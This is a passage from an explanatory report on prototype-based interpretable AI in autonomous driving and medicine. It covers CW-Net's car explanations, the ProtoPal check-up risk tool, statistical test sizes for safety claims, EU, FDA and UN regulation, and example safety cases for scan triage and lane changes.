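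It is less certain that the imaginary vehicle made the car stop. Its value peaked shortly before the stop, and across the tests the car tended to slow down when this value rose above 50 per cent. The team could have checked directly by lowering the value in a recording of the event and seeing whether the planner chose to drive on. They would still have had to find out what at that spot resembled a stopped vehicle, and a stored example would have helped. If the closest training scene had shown a car beside a kerb of the same shape, for instance, they could have investigated the kerb. Tomov says that the explanation helped the researchers resolve the fault, but does not describe the repair.

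### The cyclist

The cyclist test makes the best case for explanations of this kind, because the car stopped safely every time and its behaviour gave no sign of a fault. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and chose paths that would have led to a collision. The car's built-in rule-based systems overrode the planner. The car would have passed a test that only counted collisions, and an engineer who later changed the rule-based systems might not have known that they were preventing collisions.

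The driver was told to switch on self-driving at a speed that felt safe. After noticing the low value over several runs, the driver began switching it on at lower speeds. Kenny and colleagues attribute the change to the explanation, which is plausible, but they did not compare this driver with one who repeated the test without the screen.

Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered it. The cyclist test is a counterexample, since the car braked while the planner's output was to continue. CW-Net explains only that output, and another system can override it before it reaches the brakes. An investigator would therefore need a record of which system issued each braking command, as well as the type values.

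The low value also did not identify the fault. The screen gave the team a good reason to look for one, but they had to examine the planner to find it. In their conclusion, Kenny and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained too few cyclists, or that an adjustment meant to help with rare types may not have worked. But their own analysis of the event found that the planner lacked the right inputs, a problem that collecting more scenes with cyclists would not have solved.

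If the planner lacked the same inputs in the nuPlan simulations, it was competitive there even though it could not plan properly around cyclists. The difference of less than 1 per cent in the scores would then mean that CW-Net had reproduced this weakness along with the planner's abilities.

### What people learned from the explanations

Kenny and colleagues recreated the three events online for 120 people. One group saw CW-Net's explanations and the other saw generic ones, so that both had about the same amount to read. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's initial, mistaken view, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement. The average rating was 3.37 in the CW-Net group and 5.46 in the other group.

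The difference is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. Ratings also varied more among people who saw CW-Net's explanations, with a standard deviation of 1.63 against 0.89, so some of them probably still accepted the driver's view. The study measured only what people believed. Nobody had to take control of a car, and people who gave up the wrong explanation may not have found the right one.

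The choice of events also favoured the explanations. In all three, the driver was wrong and the screen contradicted the driver's view, so a person could do well by believing whatever the screen showed. With an average precision of 23 per cent, the screen should be misleading in many situations. A harder test would include a cone that makes the car brake while the screen shows a stopped vehicle. Physicians often accepted wrong advice in the chest X-ray experiment, and drivers might do the same.

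The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes two further studies from the published work, one with nine experts from Motional and 30 other people, and one with 99 participants. The second compared CW-Net's explanations with information about speed and steering. This is a more demanding comparison than a generic text because speed and steering also help people anticipate a car's movements. The researchers reported that CW-Net's explanations improved people's predictions, including during surprising events.

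The team recorded the data for that study on public roads while a person drove the car, so the planner's mistakes had no effect on the car or the traffic around it. The tests in which the experimental planner controlled the car took place on a private track. Zewe and Tomov both mention Las Vegas, which could give the mistaken impression that the planner had been shown to work in city traffic.

The Rundown notes that nobody has established whether CW-Net reduces crashes. It also reports the researchers' caution that they tested few scenarios and only one type of planner, that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and that a display in a production car must not distract. At 30 metres per second, a driver who looks at the screen for two seconds travels 60 metres. The safety driver could repeat the cyclist test until the low value stood out, but an ordinary driver may meet the cyclist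 only once. For now, CW-Net seems more useful to engineers who can study the values after a drive than to a driver deciding whether to brake.

### A health check-up tool in Japan

No medical study of prototypes has an equivalent of these road tests, but one project comes from a hospital with data on many people. *Prototype-Based Learning for Healthcare* (Rana, Shaker and colleagues, 2026) presents ProtoPal, a tool that the technology company NEC developed with Kurashiki Central Hospital in Japan. It estimates a person's risk of 17 diseases from a routine check-up and suggests lifestyle changes. Many Japanese adults have such check-ups every year, and staff spend a lot of time explaining the results.

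The team used the first check-up from each of 92,174 people who visited the hospital between 2012 and 2022. The inputs include age, weight, blood tests, medical history, medication and answers about smoking, diet and exercise. A doctor can read a ProtoPal prototype directly because these inputs have ordinary meanings, unlike the 4,096 numbers that represent an image in xDNN. In the team's diabetes model, the diseased prototypes have higher values for blood glucose and for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Rana and colleagues also list HDL as "bad cholesterol", an error a doctor would notice because the term normally applies to LDL.

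ProtoPal learns prototypes of diseased and healthy people by adjusting them until each person in the data is closer to a prototype of the right class than to one of the wrong class. To score a new person, it starts with the nearest prototype and moves outwards until it has found at least one of each class. It weights each prototype it has found by the inverse of its distance, and the risk score is the diseased prototypes' share of the total weight. With healthy prototypes at distances 1 and 2 and a diseased one at distance 4, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the score is 0.25 out of 1.75, or 14 per cent.

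This formula has the same weakness as softmax percentages. If all three prototypes were 100 units further away, the person would resemble none of them, but the score would be 33 per cent, which looks like an ordinary moderate risk. ProtoPal would need a separate limit on distance to flag such a person as unfamiliar.

Rana and colleagues compared ProtoPal with the Cox model, a standard statistical method for estimating how risk depends on a person's characteristics. ProtoPal had the higher AUC for 12 of the 17 diseases. The table gives the results for six of them.

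| Disease | Cox model | ProtoPal |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.817 | 0.855 |
| Angina | 0.692 | 0.771 |
| High blood pressure | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.807 | 0.751 |
| Cardiomyopathy | 0.880 | 0.800 |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) | 0.830 | 0.710 |

ProtoPal had an average AUC of 0.79 over all 17 diseases, compared with 0.78 for the Cox model. ProtoPal had the higher AUC more often, but for some diseases its AUC was much lower. Rana and colleagues do not report how many people had each disease or give margins of error, so the differences for rare diseases could be due to chance. They also did not compare ProtoPal with a black-box model or test it on people from another hospital.

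AUC depends only on ranking, so it would stay the same if ProtoPal halved everyone's score. The comparison therefore does not show that a score of 80 per cent means an 80 per cent chance of disease. To show that, the team would have to check whether about 80 in 100 people with such a score have or develop the disease.

### Simulated improvements

ProtoPal shows each person the nearest diseased prototype and the nearest healthy one, a contrast that the physicians in the chest X-ray experiment lacked. It then estimates how the person's test results would change if they adopted the healthy prototype's habits. In the published example, a diabetes score falls from 91.4 to about 47.0 per cent. The person is synthetic, so the example only illustrates the display.

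To make the estimate, ProtoPal replaces the person's habits with those of the prototype. A neural network trained on people close to that prototype then fills in matching test results. These are the results that people with such habits tend to have, and they may differ from what this person would get by changing habits. People who exercise often may also be younger, richer or free of an illness that makes exercise difficult. If so, some of the apparent benefit of exercise has another cause, and the person would not gain that part by exercising more.

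The hospital could do a first check with data it already has, since many people came back for further check-ups and the team kept only the first visit. Rana and colleagues could find people who stopped smoking or began to exercise between visits and compare their later test results with ProtoPal's estimates. A randomized trial would be more convincing because those people may have changed other things too, but a large error would show up even in this comparison.

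ProtoPal can also divide the advice into steps, each time choosing the change that lowers the estimated risk most. The team added this after doctors, psychologists and patients said in interviews that people are reluctant to change all their habits at once. Rana and colleagues hypothesize that a picture of their own "ideal healthy self" will motivate people more than a comparison with statistical norms, but they report no test of whether people understood the display, followed the plan or became healthier. They are now extending the tool so that medical staff can correct the prototypes and patients can comment on the plans.

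### Evidence from routine care

The other medical results also come from outside routine care. xDNN and the endoscopy rules classified stored images, while the participants in the EEG experiment read recordings that experts had already labelled. None of these studies was a prospective trial, in which researchers choose the software and the measure of success in advance and then follow new patients. They cannot show whether prototypes lead to earlier diagnoses, fewer unnecessary treatments or other benefits for patients.

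They also do not show whether any hospital already uses a prototype-based product, because a company can sell medical software without publishing a study of it. Trial registries and regulators' lists of approved devices are the obvious places to look, but a search for "prototype" could easily miss such a product if its entry describes what the software detects and not how it reaches its decision.

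## What evidence would justify trust

A hospital considering buying a prototype-based scan reader needs to decide what evidence of safety it would accept. "Can we trust it?" is too broad to test, so it is better to split it into narrower claims that a test could prove wrong, and to agree on a pass mark for each before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a developer could see the software score 94 per cent and then set the pass mark at 93.

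### Six claims and their tests

The table lists six claims someone could make about a scan reader or a driving module. The pass marks are only examples, because the right ones depend on how much harm an error could do.

| Claim | Test | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The software is accurate in new places | Patients or drives from hospitals or roads that supplied no training data | Miss rate below 5%, with 95% confidence, at each hospital or on each type of road |
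| It copes with rare dangerous cases | A separate set of cases for each danger | Miss rate below 1%, with 95% confidence, for each danger |
| Its explanations are faithful and stable | Small changes to the input; a mark planted in the training data of a test copy | Same winning prototype for 95% of altered images; reviewers find the mark |
| It refuses unfamiliar cases | Scans of the wrong body part, faulty cameras, unknown kinds of road | Refuses at least 95% of these and at most 5% of ordinary cases |
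| People notice its errors | An experiment with right and wrong labels, with and without prototypes | People catch more wrong labels with prototypes and reject no more right ones |
| It stays safe after release | Monitoring in use, and new tests after every change | Error and refusal rates stay below limits at which use would stop |

To judge accuracy, Bektaş and Gönen also want a margin of error on every score, and probabilities that match how often the disease occurs. Before a hospital could read xDNN's similarity scores as the chance of disease, the developer would have to convert them to probabilities and check the conversion on new patients.

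Data staining, which Omeiza and Kunze list among the ways to test whether an explanation is faithful, plants a mark in the training data. Engineers could train a copy of the scan reader on images in which every infected scan has a small grey square in one corner. The copy will probably learn to use the square. If radiologists look through its prototypes and do not report the square, they would probably miss a real fault of the same kind. A harder test would replace the square with a difference in image compression.

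A test of refusals needs a pass mark for how often the software refuses unfamiliar scans and another for how often it refuses familiar ones, because software that refused every scan would pass a test that used only unfamiliar ones. The result also applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar scan in the test. For example, software built for adult chest scans may reject every knee scan but still accept a child's chest scan.

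The experiment on noticing errors should include the display that the developer intends to sell. Omeiza and Kunze describe a driving study in which one group was told why the car had not done something else. That group outperformed those given other explanations in every type of event except near misses. This result is a reason to test a display that shows the closest prototype from the losing class.

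### How many cases are enough?

A test without any errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, since any higher miss rate would make a clean result even less likely. The bound is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3.

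The rarest lane-change action in the highway study had about 20 validation cases. Even with no errors in those cases, the upper bound on its error rate would still be about 14 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes 299 cases without an error, and more are needed if the software makes any errors.

| Misses in the test | Cases needed for a 10% bound | For a 5% bound | For a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
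| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

These numbers include only cases in which the software could have made the error. For missed infections, that means only infected patients. If one patient in ten is infected, a hospital has to test about 3,000 people to find 299. If one in a hundred is infected, it has to test about 30,000.

The cases also have to be independent, so several slices from one patient count as roughly one case. The São Paulo collection originally had 60 infected patients. A test on a fifth of them, with no patient in both the training and test sets, would include 12. Even if the software recognized all 12, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 22 per cent.

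The same arithmetic applies to hospitals. If a scan reader works well at three randomly chosen hospitals, the upper bound on the share of hospitals where it would fail is 63 per cent, however many patients each supplied. A developer can't realistically test at 59 hospitals before release, which is one reason for each buyer to run a smaller test of its own.

A test that allows no misses also fails a lot of software that meets the standard. If the true miss rate is 0.5 per cent, half the permitted level, the software has a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 cases without a miss. Allowing three misses in 773 cases raises the chance of passing to about 46 per cent. Developers who want a better chance need a larger test or software with a miss rate further below the limit.

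Developers should not keep repeating the test until their software passes. Software with a true miss rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-case test on one attempt, but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts on fresh cases. Developers must therefore register the test in advance and report every attempt.

Experiments with people can need even more cases. Suppose doctors who see only the label catch 25 per cent of the software's errors, and the developer hopes that prototypes will raise this to 40 per cent. Each group has to judge about 150 wrong labels to give the experiment an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong, as might happen in a real clinic, each group needs about 3,000 readings. The real requirement is higher still, because a doctor who misses one error may be more likely to miss the next.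 Experimenters can save time by including more wrong labels, but then doctors may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

### Why test drives are not enough

Much more testing is needed for fatal crashes because they are so rare per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the research organization RAND, uses the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is again three divided by the rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

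Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20 per cent lower, a reliable comparison would take more than ten billion miles. A larger fleet could cover the distance sooner but would expose the public to the risk that the test is supposed to rule out. If engineers change the driving software during the test, the earlier miles are not direct evidence about the new version.

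Simulation can produce a dangerous situation as often as engineers like. Suppose a fast vehicle is close behind in the next lane in one out of 1,000 lane changes, and engineers want to show that this danger causes a collision in fewer than one lane change in a million. Showing this directly would take about three million lane changes without such a collision. In simulation, 2,995 varied encounters without a collision would put the rate below one in 1,000 encounters. Since only one lane change in 1,000 involves such an encounter, the rate would then be below one in a million lane changes.

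The shortcut assumes that the simulated drivers behave like real ones, including those who brake late, and that the estimate of one encounter per 1,000 lane changes is right. Engineers can check parts of the simulation by repeating some manoeuvres on a test track. Road driving supplies the frequencies and reveals situations nobody thought to simulate. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rules, describes draft United Nations guidance with a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible.

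### Do the rules require a readable model?

None of the laws, guidance and standards described here requires an interpretable model. Regulators want evidence that the product is safe and information that people can use, and a manufacturer can provide both for a black-box model.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a requirement. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the people using them to interpret their output and use it properly, and their instructions must state their accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand what the system can and can't do, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

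A manufacturer could use prototypes to help meet these duties. It could also use a black-box model with separate performance figures for different patient groups, a post-hoc explanation and staff training. Neither choice shows that the oversight works, since the physicians in the chest X-ray experiment accepted most of the wrong advice with either kind of explanation.

These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new start dates for high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

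The EU AI Act classes a scan reader as high-risk if EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. The Act then applies alongside the medical device rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, legislators rejected a plan to move medical devices to the part of the Act under which most of its duties don't apply directly. But the European Commission can still waive individual duties where the device rules offer equal protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on simplifying the device rules would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws, so manufacturers will have to keep checking which rules apply.

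The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that software that only assists users or optimizes performance does not automatically qualify, provided its failure creates no risk to health or safety. The maker of a triage tool probably could not rely on this exclusion by arguing that the tool only orders a worklist, because a missed scan can delay urgent treatment and the software may itself be a medical device.

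If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a model before the deadline, later units of the same model are exempt until the design changes significantly. The European Union does not specify whether adding a prototype counts as a significant change, so a manufacturer might hesitate to add one. The medical device rules would still require it to deal with a dangerous fault.

Articles 13 and 14 of the Act do not apply directly to vehicles. EU vehicle law is supposed to adopt corresponding requirements later. Until it does, the maker of a lane-change module has to rely mainly on existing vehicle regulations.

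### Medical software in the United States

American law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. This seems to give developers an incentive to build readable models, except in software that analyses medical images. The FDA, the US regulator, says in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that such software remains a device because it fails a separate condition, however clear its explanation.

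A tool based on ordinary health records has a better chance of not being classified as a device. The FDA says comparison with a reference database can help a doctor understand a recommendation, and prototypes of healthy and sick patients could serve that purpose. The tool would have to use information that doctors can understand, so similarity over 4,096 unnamed numbers would be hard to defend. Its maker would also have to describe the training data and validation results in plain language. If the tool advised patients directly, it would still be a device.

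The exemption doesn't cover urgent decisions either, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. The FDA warns that people rely more on automated suggestions when they have to act quickly. They may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. Showing prototypes is therefore weak protection in an emergency department, even if it works well in a quiet reading room.

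The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), still a draft in July 2026, covers what manufacturers should submit for software that is a medical device and how they should manage the product over its lifetime. Its appendices cover usability evaluation and include an example of a "model card", a short summary of what a model is for and how well it performs, which can also be written for a black-box model.

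The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on changes after release. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For a prototype-based scan reader, the plan might allow new prototypes from named hospitals as long as the feature network stays the same and the updated software passes a test on patients whose data was not used for any earlier version.

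Prototypes make it easier to plan how to test an updated model, because engineers can rerun all their stored scans and examine those that now match a new prototype instead of an old one. They can also compare results before and after retraining a black-box network, but nothing guarantees that the changes are confined to one region of the feature space. In either case, they need new patients for the final test, because a test set that guided one repair cannot fairly measure the next.

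In November 2024, an FDA official said the agency had not authorized any device that learns continuously from its patients without anyone approving the changes, although it had authorized change control plans, Healthcare Dive reported. xDNN's ability to add prototypes as new images arrive would therefore have to be switched off or kept within an approved plan.

### Vehicle rules and standards

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation is built around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. GlobalAutoRegs lists it as number 185 and says it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The regulation also includes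 specifications for recording data, which an accident investigator will need whether or not the car uses prototypes.

The UN agreement that governs this regulation requires at least six months' notice before a new regulation takes effect, so this one could not enter into force before the last week of December 2026. It binds only the countries that apply it.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said when presenting the drafts in March that they relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on fixed tests with pass marks. Manufacturers can therefore choose the model, but they have to defend their choice. A companion regulation, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and continued monitoring after release.

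The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN regulations on automated driving but described them as a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for a UN working group on 7–11 December 2026 includes the safety-case provisions and end-to-end systems. These systems use neural networks for the whole task from sensing to planning, so an auditor has few intermediate results to examine.

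Manufacturers also use voluntary standards to build their safety cases. ISO 21448 (current edition 2022) covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera fails to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the AI components of road vehicles, including their safety requirements, training data and monitoring in use. UL 4600 sets out what the safety case for an automated vehicle should address. None of the three prescribes a type of model. A manufacturer can cite prototypes as part of its evidence, but must still show that the car handles the dangerous situations.

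Bektaş and Gönen write that black-box models struggle to gain regulatory approval in health care because they lack transparency. Regulators may well ask more questions about a model that nobody can inspect, but a manufacturer can answer them with test results.

### A safety case for sorting scans

Suppose a hospital wants to use xDNN to sort its chest scans. Scans that the software labels urgent go to the front of the queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan within a day. The software can't send anyone home, so the direct effect of its errors is delay. The safety case needs evidence that these delays are rare and short enough to accept.

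| Claim | Main evidence | What the prototypes contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses fewer than 5% of urgent scans | At most one miss among 93 urgent patients at this hospital | Nothing about the miss rate; their patient numbers can show overlap between training and test |
| Its labels do not depend on the scanner | Separate results for each scanner, with similar patients | A warning if the winning prototypes usually come from the same scanner as the new scan |
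| Unfamiliar scans go straight to a radiologist | Refusal tests with damaged files and the wrong body parts | The similarity score on which the refusal depends |
| Radiologists still read "not urgent" scans carefully | An experiment that includes wrong labels | Nothing until the experiment shows a benefit |
| Every scan is read within a day | The hospital's records of reading times | Nothing |

If one scan in ten is urgent, the hospital needs about 930 patients to test the miss rate. Radiologists should read the scans without seeing the software's labels, so that the labels can't influence the readings they are compared with.

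The hospital would also have to justify the 5 per cent limit. If it handles 20,000 scans a year and 2,000 are urgent, the limit would allow 100 urgent scans to be missed each year. Those patients would wait longer than they do now, because the flagged scans would be read first. The hospital has to weigh this delay against faster treatment for the other 1,900. It could limit the delay by moving any scan still unread after a few hours to the front of the queue, whatever its label.

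After release, the hospital would see false alarms quickly but might never learn that the software had missed a disease if the radiologist also overlooked it. It could have a second radiologist read a random sample of the "not urgent" scans without seeing the label or the first report. It could also track how often the software refuses a scan and how similar new scans are to their winning prototypes. If the similarity scores drop after the hospital buys a new scanner, somebody should repeat the tests, though accuracy could also change while the scores stay steady.

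### A safety case for changing lanes

The safety case for a motorway lane-change module has to cover much more than the prototype rules. In this example, the module proposes a lane change and a separate safety check can block it, as in Ford's simulation.

| Claim | Main evidence | What the prototype rules contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The module does not cut in front of fast vehicles | 2,995 varied simulated encounters without a failure, with some repeated on a test track | A reader can find that a rule ignores the vehicle behind |
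| The sensors detect those vehicles in time | Tests at different distances and in different weather and light | Nothing |
| The safety check blocks dangerous proposals | Engineers feed it unsafe proposals and count how many it blocks | Nothing |
| The car stays in its lane when a situation is unfamiliar | Refusal tests, including lanes that end | The similarity score on which the refusal depends |
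| Investigators can reconstruct each decision | A trial reconstruction from the car's records | The winning prototype and its closest rival |

Reading a rule can reveal a missing input before anyone drives the car. But a rule that includes every relevant input may still give the fast vehicle too little weight, so reading it can't replace the simulated encounters. The contributions in the table also depend on the rules controlling the car, rather than just imitating a neural network that controls it.

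The module and the safety check work well together only if they fail for different reasons. If the module makes an unsafe proposal in one encounter in 1,000, the check misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000, and the two failures are unrelated, an unsafe proposal gets through in one encounter in a million. But if both rely on the same rear sensor, dirt on that sensor can make both fail at once. Engineers therefore have to test the whole system with the sensor blocked or disturbed, however well they understand the rules.

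Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer can count how often the safety check blocks a proposal. A rise after an update would be an early warning that the module has become worse, even if there has been no collision. After adding a prototype, the manufacturer should rerun the simulated encounters and include new ones close to the situation the prototype was meant to correct. Comparing old and new decisions on recorded data would not be enough, because it is only an open-loop test.

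### A readable model or a more accurate one?

Suppose a hospital has to choose between a black-box model that misses 3 per cent of patients with a disease and a prototype model that misses 5 per cent. Among 2,000 patients with the disease, that is 60 misses against 100. If doctors catch a quarter of the misses with either model, 45 remain with the black box and 75 with the prototype model. To match the black box, the prototype model's explanations would have to help doctors catch 55 of its 100 misses, more than twice the rate without them. The experiments with clinicians so far give no reason to expect such an improvement.

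The argument for the black-box model is that it saves patients, even though nobody can explain how it recognized their disease. A hospital that rejects it in favor of a readable model accepts extra harm now for a benefit it may not be able to show.

The first argument for the prototype model is that the other model's two-point lead may not be real. Researchers would need about 1,500 patients with the disease for each model to reliably distinguish miss rates of 3 and 5 per cent, or somewhat fewer if both models were tested on the same scans. Many published comparisons are far smaller. The lead may also come from a shortcut, such as recognizing a scanner, and disappear at the next hospital. Prototypes can help engineers find such a shortcut and trace a single wrong diagnosis, which matters to a patient who wants to know what happened and to a manufacturer who has to prevent a recurrence.

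These advantages should persuade a hospital to choose the prototype model if both models perform about equally well on new patients. If a large external test confirms that the black box misses fewer diagnoses, and doctors do not catch more errors with prototypes, the black box is the better choice for diagnosis. The comparison should measure how well the doctor and the software perform together, because their joint result determines the patient's treatment.

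In autonomous vehicles, prototypes mainly help the engineers who study them before or after a drive. If a black-box planner has fewer collisions than a prototype-based one in realistic closed-loop tests, developers would need a very good reason to deploy the planner with more readable rules instead.

A hospital can sometimes use both models. It could let the black box label the scans and ask a second radiologist to read any scan on which the prototype model disagrees. If the two models' errors were unrelated, both would miss only 0.15 per cent of patients with the disease, or 3 out of 2,000. The real figure would be higher, because a faint lesion is difficult for both models, especially if they share a feature network. The hospital would also have to pay for the extra readings and test whether the second radiologist catches enough of the missed cases to justify the cost.
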